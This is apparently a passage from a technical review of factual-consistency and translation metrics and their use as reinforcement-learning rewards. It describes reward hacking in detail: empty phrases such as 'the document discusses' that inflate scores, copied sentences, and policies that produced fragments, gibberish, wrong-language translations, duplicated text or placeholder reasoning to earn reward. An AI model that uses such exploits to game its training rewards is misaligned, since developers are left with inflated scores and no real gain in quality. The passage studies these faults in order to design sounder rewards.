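Question-answering metrics turn the summary into questions about the article. A program picks out short phrases from the summary, and one model writes a question that each phrase answers. Another model answers the questions from the article alone. The metric compares the two sets of answers and averages the results.

For the bridge summary, the questions might be "Who closed the bridge?", "When did the city close the bridge?", "What did inspectors find?" and "How many beams had cracks?" The article gives matching answers to three questions but no answer to the one about the date, so the score is 3/4. The metric Q² compares the answers with an entailment model, so different wordings of the same answer can match. QuestEval also generates questions from the article and answers them from the summary, to test whether the summary covers the important content.

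The Q² score depends on which questions the program generates. In an example from Honovich and colleagues, the source text said that French police had interviewed a politician and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work, and the generated text said the claims were that she "worked illegally". Most of the questions had the same answer in both texts, so Q² gave a high score.

### Entailment

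An entailment model can take the whole article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis, and the metric is the probability that the article entails the summary. If the summary adds a date that the article neither implies nor contradicts, a good entailment model should give the summary a low score.

SummaC works sentence by sentence instead. It splits both texts and computes an entailment probability for every pair of sentences. With invented but plausible numbers, the bridge example would look like this:

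| Article sentence | "The city closed the bridge on 12 March." | "Inspectors found cracks in two beams." |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found cracks … | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| The city closed the bridge … | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Repairs will cost … | 0.01 | 0.01 |

SummaC averages the highest number in each column, 0.30 and 0.98, to get 0.64. A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a small trained network. Both versions work poorly on a sentence such as "The city closed a bridge with two cracked beams", which follows from the first two sentences of the article together but from neither alone.

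### Trained scorers

Developers can also train a model to score a text's consistency with an article directly. The results depend heavily on the training examples. FactCC's developers used fixed rules to produce consistent and inconsistent training summaries. UniEval frames the check as a yes-or-no question for a language model. AlignScore splits the texts, scores the parts with a model trained on a range of language tasks, and aggregates the scores. MiniCheck is a model with 770 million parameters, trained on synthetic errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiniCheck matches GPT-4's accuracy on a standard benchmark at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

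In *SEAHORSE*, Clark and colleagues (2023) had full-time raters answer up to six questions about each of 96,645 summaries in six languages. One question was about *attribution*, which is whether the article supports all the information in the summary. The researchers then trained their metrics, using a model with 13 billion parameters, to predict the raters' yes-or-no answers.

A trained scorer might give the first sentence of the bridge summary a score of 0.2 and the second 0.95. It produces no list of questions or claims, so a developer can't see whether the date or something else caused the low score.

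### Splitting into claims

A sentence can be partly right, so claim-based metrics use a language model to split the text into *atomic* claims that each state one fact. The bridge summary contains four: the city closed the bridge, the closure was on 12 March, inspectors found cracks, and the cracks were in two beams. The metrics then check each claim against the evidence, and the score is the share of claims that pass, which is 3/4 here.

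Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, applied this method to 50,400 summaries by 28 models. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to split the summaries into 1.1 million claims and check each one against the original conversation. Before that check, three other models looked for claims that the splitting step had invented, and flagged only 0.22% of the claims. The one-sentence summary "The city closed the bridge" would get a perfect score for factual consistency even if it left out other key facts, so they also scored completeness, the share of a conversation's key facts that a summary contains.

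FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore split text in the same way but check the claims against outside evidence, so they measure factuality rather than consistency. FActScore uses Wikipedia, while SAFE and VeriScore query a search engine. VeriScore first discards unverifiable statements, such as opinions. If a news site reports that the bridge did close on 12 March, all four claims pass.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, used these three metrics and a fourth, FaStFact, to compare human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries scored higher by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. On one dataset, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms, human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source counted as evidence, but recovered when outside evidence also counted. The researchers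 attribute this to people more often adding true background on purpose, and models more often inventing what they add.

### The effect of adding a copied sentence

Most of these metrics average over words, questions, sentences or claims, so a model can raise its score by adding correct material without fixing the error. For example, it could append the article's sentence about repair costs to the bridge summary.

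| Metric | Original summary | Copied sentence added | Date deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Question answering | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Entailment by sentence (SummaC) | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Supported claims | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1 |

Deleting the date raises the score more than copying does, but the model first has to find the unsupported detail, while copying works for every article. Honovich and colleagues suggest using the lowest score of any part instead of the average. This would remove the benefit of copying, although they expect it to introduce more errors of another kind. A sound summary would also fail if the entailment model wrongly rejected just one part.

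Even a perfect consistency metric would favour copying to some extent, because copied text is always consistent. In the SEAHORSE data, a PaLM model given one example often copied the beginning of the article. In four of the six languages, human raters judged its summaries to be supported by the article more often than those of a PaLM model trained for the task. Clark and colleagues think copying is the likely reason. The same raters judged the trained model's summaries better at capturing the main ideas.

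### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads the article, the summary and a description of the criterion, and returns a rating. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, describe a common way to obtain the number. They take the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens "1" to "5" as its next word, rescale them to sum to one, and calculate the expected rating:

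$$\sum_{s=1}^{5} s\, P(s)$$

If a judge gives the bridge summary a 5 with probability 0.5, a 4 with probability 0.4 and a 3 with probability 0.1, the expected rating is 4.4, which Haldar and colleagues round to 4. They would also round 3.6 to 4. In GRPO, a group whose outputs all round to 4 provides no training signal, so the unrounded number is a more useful reward.

Unlike the other methods, a judge has no fixed rule for combining the good and bad parts of a summary. It could fail the bridge summary because of the date or overlook the date, and the rating alone would not show which facts it had checked.

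### Agreement with human judgement

Early studies mostly tested whether a metric could rank systems correctly. Honovich and colleagues instead tested 12 metrics on individual texts. They converted 11 existing datasets, covering summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrase, to one format that labels each text as consistent or inconsistent with its source. The table gives average AUCs over nine of the datasets, excluding two that overlap with SummaC's training data.

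| Metric | Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ANLI, SummaC and Q² | Combination | 86.0 |
| ANLI | Entailment, whole text | 81.5 |
| SummaC | Entailment, by sentence | 81.4 |
| Q² | Question answering | 80.7 |
| BARTScore | Probability of the text given the source | 72.2 |
| BERTScore | Embedding overlap | 71.4 |
| QuestEval | Question answering | 71.4 |
| FactCC | Trained scorer | 66.7 |
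| F1 | Word overlap | 63.8 |

The gap between Q² and QuestEval shows that a metric's quality depends on more than its method. Q² used models with 11 billion parameters, and size also helped with entailment, where a smaller model scored 4.7 points lower. The three best metrics all did worse on sources longer than about 200 words. Averaging them helped because their mistakes were partly different.

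Some of the metrics' apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. The researchers examined 80 texts that all three of the best metrics had misclassified and found that 35 had the wrong label, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the summaries came from models that made cruder errors than current models do. Even then, the best metrics missed errors confined to a small part of a text, and these make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

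By 2025, many developers had turned to LLM judges. That October, Gehrmann tested six of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on attribution in 7,793 summaries from SEAHORSE. The judges received the same instructions as the human raters and agreed with them 70.1% to 73.9% of the time. Their correlations with the human answers ranged from 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for SEAHORSE's own trained metric, 0.43 for an entailment model, and 0.13 for word overlap.

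The trained metric has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from the same group of raters. It could have learned their habits as well as the criterion, and Gehrmann mentions such artefacts as a possible explanation. Its 0.59 also appears to come from the original evaluation, which used a larger set of summaries. The human labels are uncertain too. Two SEAHORSE raters assessing the same summary for attribution agreed 73% of the time, so the best judges matched a rater about as often as another rater would have.

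GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that both respond to similar features of the text. If so, both differ from people in many of the same cases, and averaging their scores into one reward would not remove those differences.

Other comparisons give mixed results. Gehrmann cites one study in which LLM judges outperformed dedicated metrics in a similar setting, and another in which LLM judges' ratings of summaries correlated poorly with human ratings. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compares 14 metrics on seven datasets using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated. On factual consistency, SummaC came closest to human ratings, with a tau of 0.65 on news summaries and 0.70 on summaries of scientific papers. LLM judges were better at assessing fluency and coherence. The metrics built for factual consistency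 transferred poorly to specialised domains.

Haldar's group measured how well language models agreed with experts when rating news summaries. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On consistency, Gemma 3 reached 0.64 with the median expert and Qwen 3.5 reached 0.53. The group then trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict the experts' ratings from the models' internal activations. The best probe for Qwen 3.5 reached 0.69, so the model's activations contained information about consistency that its rating did not reflect. The best probe for Gemma 3 reached only 0.56, below the model's own rating. Summaries of the same article could appear in both the training and test data, so the probes may have learned features of particular articles or systems.

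The strongest support for model judges comes from comparisons of whole systems, but training depends on how a judge ranks single outputs. Liu and colleagues had five models rate summaries and excluded each model's ratings of its own work. The judges ranked the human summary above a given model's summary 70% to 95% of the time, and human annotators did so 66% to 90% of the time. Both groups rated the human summaries higher for faithfulness.

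### Metrics and reward models as the same tool

Gehrmann's experiment is part of a wider argument that metrics and reward models do the same job. Researchers in the two fields seldom use each other's work, and fewer than 10% of the citations in their papers are to the other field. One benchmark for reward models had presented difficult translations as a case that needed "more sophisticated mechanisms", but no translation metric had been tested on it. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters. It chose the better translation from English into Chinese 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, it did so 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

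Reward model benchmarks usually test whether a model picks the best of several outputs, and ignore how large the differences between its scores are. Training uses those differences, as the advantages in the bridge example show. Metrics are often poorly calibrated, so a gap of 0.1 may correspond to a large difference in quality in one case and none in another. Gehrmann recommends that benchmarks report calibration and performance on single outputs, but still advises against using metrics and reward models interchangeably, because of Goodhart's law.

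### Surface features and hard cases

A metric can agree with human judgments by relying on features that only correlate with factual consistency. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) examined six metrics for this problem in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and an LLM judge based on GPT-4o-mini.

They first trained a small neural network to predict human consistency labels from surface features only, including word overlap, the share of the summary's names that also occur in the source, the share of new words, and the summary's length relative to the source. The network had no access to the meaning of either text. They called a summary easy if the network classified it correctly with high confidence, hard if the network was confidently wrong, and medium otherwise.

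All six metrics separated consistent from inconsistent summaries best on easy cases and much less well on hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv declined sharply, while the other four did fairly well on medium cases but poorly on hard ones. The metrics therefore seem to rely partly on the same surface features as the network. Wrong labels may explain some of the decline, since a mislabeled summary is likely to look hard, and Honovich and colleagues had found many wrong labels among difficult cases.

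A metric that relies on word overlap could reward a policy during training for staying close to the source's wording, even when the policy misstates how the words relate.

### Corrections and harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace next compared two kinds of change to summaries that annotators had marked as inconsistent. In the first, a person corrected the errors and changed as little else as possible. A good metric should score the corrected version higher. In the second, a GPT-4 model edited the summaries in ways that should not affect their accuracy, by reordering sentences, paraphrasing, simplifying, shortening, replacing words with synonyms or rephrasing with a negation. Another edit added an irrelevant sentence from the source.

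Only the LLM judge reliably distinguished corrections from harmless edits. QuestEval's scores did not improve meaningfully after corrections, and SummaC-Conv's did not rise. UniEval and MiniCheck often gave lower scores to sentences rephrased with a negation, although the meaning had not changed. For most metrics, adding the irrelevant sentence raised the score at least as much as correcting the errors did. Part of the reason is that a consistent sentence raises any average, as the table for the bridge summary shows. The researchers argue that adding one should still not lift an uncorrected summary's score above a corrected one's.

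The model that wrote the harmless edits may occasionally have introduced an error, which would justify a lower score, and the researchers checked only some of the examples. But such errors can't explain why a metric failed to respond to the human corrections.

This experiment most closely resembles the comparisons used in training, because each pair of versions has the same source and nearly the same text. Gharsallah and colleagues describe a related benchmark, BUMP, with 889 pairs in which people inserted a single error into a summary. The BUMP paper reports that the metrics best at separating consistent from inconsistent summaries in general were not always the most reliable at ranking the two versions in a pair.

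### Phrases without content

The final manipulation deliberately tried to inflate scores with text that contains no facts about the source. Ramprasad and Wallace collected the summaries that each metric scored highest and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them. They used these pairs to compose the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence that asserts consistency, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses", and varied it slightly to suit each metric.

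On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending them to real summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting a factual error did. The increase was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by small models, such as Llama-7B, and large ones, such as GPT-4. The LLM judge's scores barely changed.

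Ramprasad and Wallace also show individual cases, which they picked for their large effects:

| Metric | Original text | Phrase alone | Text with phrase | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The last column is the average of the two scores before it. For UniEval and MiniCheck, this average equals the score of the combined text, so the phrase seems to have counted as one more well-supported sentence. For SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, the combined text scored well above the average, so the phrase must have had some further effect. The AlignScore example is a claim about the release date of the PlayStation 4. The added phrase contained no information about the date but raised the score from the lower half of the scale to well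 inside the upper half.

Ramprasad and Wallace defend testing the metrics on summaries that end in such phrases, which the metrics' developers may not have had in mind, because the developers present the metrics as suitable for any document and summary. The case for these tests is stronger when a metric is used as a reward, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, whether or not the developers expected it. The fragment also came from the wording of real high-scoring summaries, so a policy may produce something similar by chance, which training could then reinforce.

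We can estimate the size of the effect from the theory of the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's summaries contain such a phrase, and the phrase adds 0.12 to the score, with everything else equal. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in DeepSeekMath, the odds of the phrase rise by a factor of $e^{0.12/0.04}$, or about 20, so 17% of the best policy's summaries contain it. With $\beta = 0.02$, the share is 80%.

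### When the source contradicts the judge's knowledge

The LLM judge did best in these tests but had a different weakness. It may check a summary against facts it learned during training instead of against the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this by pairing claims from Wikipedia with altered articles that supported a false version of each claim. If an altered article gives the wrong birthplace for someone, the judge should rate a summary with that birthplace as consistent and one with the true birthplace as inconsistent.

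The judge scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with ordinary articles, and in about 3% with altered articles, where the unsupported summary was the true one. The average gap between the two scores was also narrower with altered articles. The errors on altered articles all favour replacing the source's content with claims from the judge's training data. A policy trained on such a judge could learn to do this without flagging it when it summarises fiction, disputed claims or news from after the judge was trained.

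The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so its resistance to empty phrases and its rate of source conflicts may not carry over to newer models.

### Adding errors one step at a time

An experiment published in September 2026 favours claim-based metrics over judges. Gharsallah and colleagues started with 100 questions people had typed into Google and their answers from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer, then wrote four more versions, each with more errors than the last. In one example, the first altered version moves the adoption of the US Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August 1776. The next also changes the year, and the last says the colonies broke away from Spanish rule. A metric that tracks accuracy should score each version lower than the one before.

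The researchers measured the correlation between scores and version number, where −1 would be perfect. Six LLM judges had correlations of −0.62 to −0.74. RAGAS, which uses GPT-4o-mini to split the answer into claims and compare them with the correct answer, reached −0.87. A cheaper variant uses an open model to split the answer and an entailment model to check the claims. With Llama 3.3 as the open model, it reached −0.83, compared with −0.74 for the same Llama model used as a judge. The method therefore mattered even when the language model stayed the same, though the variant also used an entailment model.

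The test suits claim-based metrics because the altered answers differ in how many facts are wrong, which is what these metrics count. A judge might reasonably give similar ratings to an answer with one serious error and an answer with three. The test also compares answers with a known correct answer, which a summariser's training program does not have. The experiments first appeared in a 2025 workshop paper, so the judges are not recent models. Two evaluators compared a sample of the altered answers with versions written by experts and mostly found them equally good, but their individual choices agreed little more than they would by chance.

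This result is consistent with the judge's resistance in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests. Gharsallah and colleagues changed the facts and measured whether scores fell, while Ramprasad and Wallace added empty phrases and measured whether scores stayed the same. As Gharsallah and colleagues point out, a metric can respond accurately to new errors and still be easy to inflate. A metric used as a reward has to do well on both tests, but Gharsallah and colleagues ran only the first.

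### Existing outputs and trained outputs

All of these tests score texts that were not optimized for the metric. Current models' summaries already contain few unsupported claims. In Zhou and colleagues' evaluation, the source supported 96.4% of GPT-5's claims and 93.9% of claims from a reasoning version of Qwen3. At these rates, a metric that wrongly rejects a few per cent of claims produces about as many false rejections as there are unsupported claims. When a policy of this quality writes four summaries of one article, the highest score may go to the summary that happened to avoid a false rejection. The policy then learns to avoid whatever the metric tends to reject, which could include paraphrase, negation or any detail that requires combining two sentences.

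Rare faults, like the loophole in the earlier example, also hardly affect agreement scores. Manipulation tests can find these faults, but only if the researchers thought to try the changes that expose them. A judge that is unaffected by "the document discusses" may still respond to some other phrase, and a policy that generates millions of summaries in training will produce far more variations than any test covers.

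The tests are more useful for rejecting metrics than for approving them. If a metric's scores do not rise when a person corrects a summary, training on it will do little to make a policy more accurate. For a metric that passes, the evidence that matters is whether human ratings of the policy's outputs have risen along with the score after training.

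## Training experiments with overlap and translation metrics

Since 2016, researchers have asked people to rate the outputs of models trained with a metric as the reward. The early experiments mostly used the overlap metrics BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR. Metric scores usually rose, while human ratings stayed level or fell. Metrics trained on human judgements later gave better results but also had faults. In 2025, plain BLEU worked well as a reward for general instruction following.

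### Counting shared words

BLEU counts *n-grams*, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. For each length from one to four, it finds the precision $p_n$, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP, which lowers the score of an output that is too short:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big( \tfrac{1}{4} \sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n \Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \min\big(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\big)$$

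Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. Suppose the reference translation is "The city closed the bridge to all traffic after the inspection" and a model writes "The city closed the bridge after the inspection". All eight of its words match, as do 6 of its 7 pairs, 4 of its 6 triples and 2 of its 5 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these four fractions is 0.69. The output has 8 words and the reference has 11, so the brevity penalty is also 0.69. BLEU is the product of the two, 0.48. Papers usually multiply this by 100.

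ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the output and the reference share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the example, this series is eight words long. It covers all of the output and 8/11 of the reference, and the harmonic mean of those two shares is 0.84.

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
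|---|---|---|
| The city closed the bridge after the inspection | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| The city opened the bridge to all traffic after the inspection | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Officials shut the crossing to vehicles once inspectors had finished | 0 | 0.19 |

The false sentence scores highest on both metrics, and the accurate paraphrase scores lowest. The paraphrase gets a BLEU of exactly zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. This rarely matters when researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, as its designers intended. In training, each output needs its own score, so researchers use a smoothed or modified version.

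METEOR matches single words, accepts stems and synonyms as well as exact matches, and gives recall more weight than precision.

### Higher scores without better text

Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a neural network to predict the next word of human translations until it stopped improving, then refined it with reinforcement learning. Their reward, GLEU, pools n-grams of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision and recall. For the shortened bridge sentence, 20 n-grams match, so precision is 20/26 and recall is 20/38. GLEU is therefore 20/38, or 0.53.

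In English-to-French translation, this refinement raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. People fluent in both languages then rated translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rating was 4.46 before the refinement and 4.44 after it, compared with 4.82 for human translations. Wu and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small, that raters could not notice such a small gain, or that BLEU does not match what people value, but the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

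Adjusting the program that searches for the best translation produced some of the same BLEU gain without reinforcement learning. On development data, the adjustment added 1.1 points for an unrefined model but only 0.2 points for a refined one. It favours translations that cover the whole source sentence, which the refined models had already learned to produce. The team left reinforcement learning out of its tests on Google's production data because it was unclear whether the higher BLEU scores reflected better translations.

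In summarisation, the ratings fell sharply. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on news articles with ROUGE-L as the reward. The baseline was the score of the summary that the model wrote when it always chose the most probable word. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
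|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both objectives combined | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L often ended its summaries with fragments. One summary of a motor-racing article included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and several stray full stops. It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the ordinary model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. The fragments contain words likely to appear in a reference, and ROUGE does not check grammar. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

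Training on both the reward and next-word prediction kept about two fifths of the ROUGE-L gain and produced the highest human ratings. Next-word prediction works similarly to a KL penalty here, since it keeps the policy close to fluent text.

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, also kept next-word prediction in their objective, but that safeguard did not work for them. Their model read a passage with a marked answer and wrote a question to fit the answer. One reward was the accuracy of a question-answering system on the generated question, and the other was the probability that a separate language model assigned to the question. Neither reward measured overlap with a reference.

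Training on both rewards improved both scores. But when three people rated each of 300 questions from 1 to 5, average fluency fell from 3.34 to 3.05 and relevance from 3.12 to 2.75. Training on a single reward produced more obvious exploits. For a passage about the founders of the United Methodist Church, the model trained on question answering wrote "who in anglicans ?", which only points to where the answer occurs in the passage. The model trained on the language model's probabilities repeated one phrase in a loop.

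Both rewards correlated positively with human ratings, at 0.44 for relevance and 0.36 for fluency. The scores identified bad questions fairly well but did not separate good questions from mediocre ones. Hosking and Riedel therefore suggest using them to filter or rerank finished questions. A narrower reward can still help with a particular fault. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020) reports that a reward for relevance reduced "ghost entity" errors, in which a question mentions something absent from the document.

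The clearest example of a metric rewarding nonsense comes from storytelling. In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a model to write a short story about five photographs, using a different metric as the reward in each of four runs. One metric was CIDEr, which measures similarity to several references at once.

| Reward | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
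| None | 34.8 | 29.7 | 13.7 | 8.7 |
| METEOR | 40.2 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU | 34.6 | 29.0 | 13.9 | 8.9 |
| CIDEr | 34.9 | 29.7 | 13.8 | 8.1 |

A typical story from the model trained with METEOR as its reward begins "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and continues with strings of "the", "to" and "of". Training on ROUGE-L also produced gibberish. Training on BLEU or CIDEr had little effect. Many different stories can fit the same photographs, so even sensible outputs often scored close to zero, which provided little training signal.

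Wang and colleagues also showed people a machine-written story beside a human one and asked which a person had written. People mistook the machine's story for the human one 22% of the time when it came from the model without reinforcement learning, 23% for the BLEU run and 14% for the CIDEr run. The test did not include the METEOR and ROUGE-L runs. The researchers' method replaces the metric with a reward model that keeps learning to tell human stories from the policy's as the policy changes. People mistook its stories for human ones 38% of the time, although its scores on the automatic metrics barely improved and its METEOR score was only 35.0.

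### Whether the reward teaches anything new

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that the reward might have little to do with the gains in BLEU. During reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the tokens it samples. A trained translation model nearly always samples the tokens it already ranks highest, so it may never sample better tokens that it ranks lower.

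One simulation of reinforcement learning used 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities from a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the correct token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most probable at the start, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, the correct token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In a real translation model, when the top choice was wrong, the correct token was in fourth place or lower about half the time. Training that model on expected BLEU raised its score only from 30.31 to 30.73.

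Choshen and colleagues proposed that such gains come from *peakiness*, the concentration of probability on tokens that were already likely. This can happen even if every output gets the same reward. Suppose a model gives the word "bridge" a probability of 90%, every sample gets a reward of 1, and there is no baseline. Training raises the word's score by an amount proportional to 0.1 in the 90% of cases where the model samples it, and lowers the score by an amount proportional to 0.9 in the other 10%. These changes cancel on average, but a run with only a few samples in each context will often include only the small increases. In their translation experiments, a constant reward improved BLEU about as much as a real one.

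Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that this is not the whole explanation. If it were, using a metric as a reward would have little effect, whether the metric was good or bad. They trained German–English models on BLEU in two situations. In one, the model had already learned from the same kind of text, and BLEU rose from 34.1 to at most 34.7. They suggest that such small effects could explain why a constant reward had appeared to work as well as a real one.

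In the other situation, the model had learned from a different kind of text and had much more room to improve, starting from a BLEU score of 20.4. A constant reward added almost nothing, while plain REINFORCE with a BLEU reward reached 22.6. Subtracting a running average of past rewards raised this to 24.5, because training could then make below-average translations less likely. A method that compares five translations of each sentence reached 27.1. Ordinary training on the reference translations reached 29.4, but it requires the references themselves, not just a score.

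They also found that training could move correct tokens up from low ranks, especially when the model sampled more varied outputs. GRPO's baseline and its use of several samples for each input both helped here. The dispute was over whether the model learns from the reward, and both sides measured the results mainly in BLEU. Their findings do not show whether people would prefer the translations.

### Metrics trained on human judgements

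Unlike BLEU, learned metrics can give a good paraphrase a high score. BLEURT is a neural network that compares a translation with a reference and predicts how people would rate it. COMET also uses the source sentence, and COMETKiwi needs only the source and the translation. xCOMET and Google's MetricX can work with or without a reference.

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu et al., 2021) compared BLEURT with smoothed BLEU as the reward. Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT scores by a large margin, while training on smoothed BLEU brought a limited gain. In a human evaluation, translations from the models trained on BLEURT preserved more of the source's meaning (adequacy) and left out less of it (coverage).

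*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan et al., 2023) trained translation models against several metrics and found fixed texts that BLEURT scores highly whatever the source sentence is. A policy that learns to produce such a text can earn a high reward without translating anything.

More recent systems apply GRPO to large language models. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on 13,130 English–Chinese translation examples, using BLEU, COMETKiwi, or the sum of the two as the reward. They used no KL penalty. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, translating from English into Chinese.

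| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| Both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

From English into Chinese, training on COMETKiwi lowered BLEU by eight points, while training on BLEU hardly changed the other two metrics. From Chinese into English, training on BLEU lowered COMETKiwi from 68.3 to 65.4. Feng and colleagues describe the BLEU model's translations as literal and the COMETKiwi model's as freer but faithful to the meaning. The mixed reward gave the best balance, and the model trained on it had a slightly higher average over the three metrics than GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024.

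These comparisons rely on automatic metrics, and xCOMET is not fully independent of COMETKiwi because both were trained on human ratings in much the same way. The rewards also included a bonus for putting the reasoning and the translation in separate marked sections. Llama and Tower models often earned this bonus by filling the reasoning section with placeholder text. The Qwen model translated about as well when trained without a reasoning section.

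Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese video company Bilibili, wanted to translate colloquial subtitles. In *RIVAL*, they trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of a smaller Qwen model, and it did so 99.5% of the time. When they used it to train the Qwen model, the reward rose steadily, but the Qwen model began to add content that was not in the subtitles, and it did worse than a model trained directly on GPT-4o's translations.

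The high accuracy was misleading because all the training pairs compared the same two systems. The reward model had learned to separate those systems' translations but had not been trained on the kinds of text that the policy began to produce. Li and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the policy's latest outputs before each new round of policy training. They also trained it to predict BLEU scores, which made the process more stable.

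### Holes in MetricX

In March 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues showed in *Mending the Holes* that a leading metric can fail completely as a reward. They wanted to improve translation for languages with few human translations to learn from, so they needed a metric that works without reference translations. They chose MetricX, which had agreed best with human ratings in an international comparison in 2024.

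After LLaMAX, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on MetricX alone, the share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. MetricX does not check whether a translation is in the requested language. In one example, where the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.4 and an English paraphrase scored −3.1, on a scale from −25 to 0 where 0 is perfect. The training included a small KL penalty, which did not prevent the collapse. The policy did not have to discover a rare behavior to exploit the metric, since about one in thirteen of its translations was already in the wrong language before training.

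The researchers found several other faults, which they call holes. MetricX gave high scores to translations that added or omitted content. A very small Qwen model learned to write its translation twice in every output, which the larger models never did. MetricX accepts a source, a translation and an optional reference as one continuous text, so it treated the second copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly.

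Their remedy, WALAR, adds two checks to the reward. A language-identification program gives any translation in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. For the rest, the reward is

$$r = \text{MetricX} + 20 \cdot F_1$$

where $F_1$ measures how well the words of the two sentences correspond. An embedding model pairs words with similar meanings. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the length of the translation, recall is the same number divided by the length of the source, and $F_1$ is their harmonic mean. Suppose a source has ten words and a ten-word translation contains nine matches. Its $F_1$ is 0.9, which adds 18 to the reward. If the model pads the translation with five more words that match nothing, precision falls to 0.6 and the addition shrinks to 14.4.

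The two checks fixed different faults. Scores in the table are averages for translation from seven languages into all the others. The program that computed xCOMET gave its minimum score to translations in the wrong language.

| Reward | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX and both checks (WALAR) | 18.1 | 70.3 |

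With only the language check, xCOMET rose but BLEU fell below its starting value, because the model added unnecessary content that xCOMET did not penalise. A developer who relied on xCOMET would have chosen this version. The researchers used BLEU to set the weight of 20, partly because training on one neural metric may inflate the scores of others. BLEU is a crude measure of quality, but it could reveal the problem because the policy had not trained on it.

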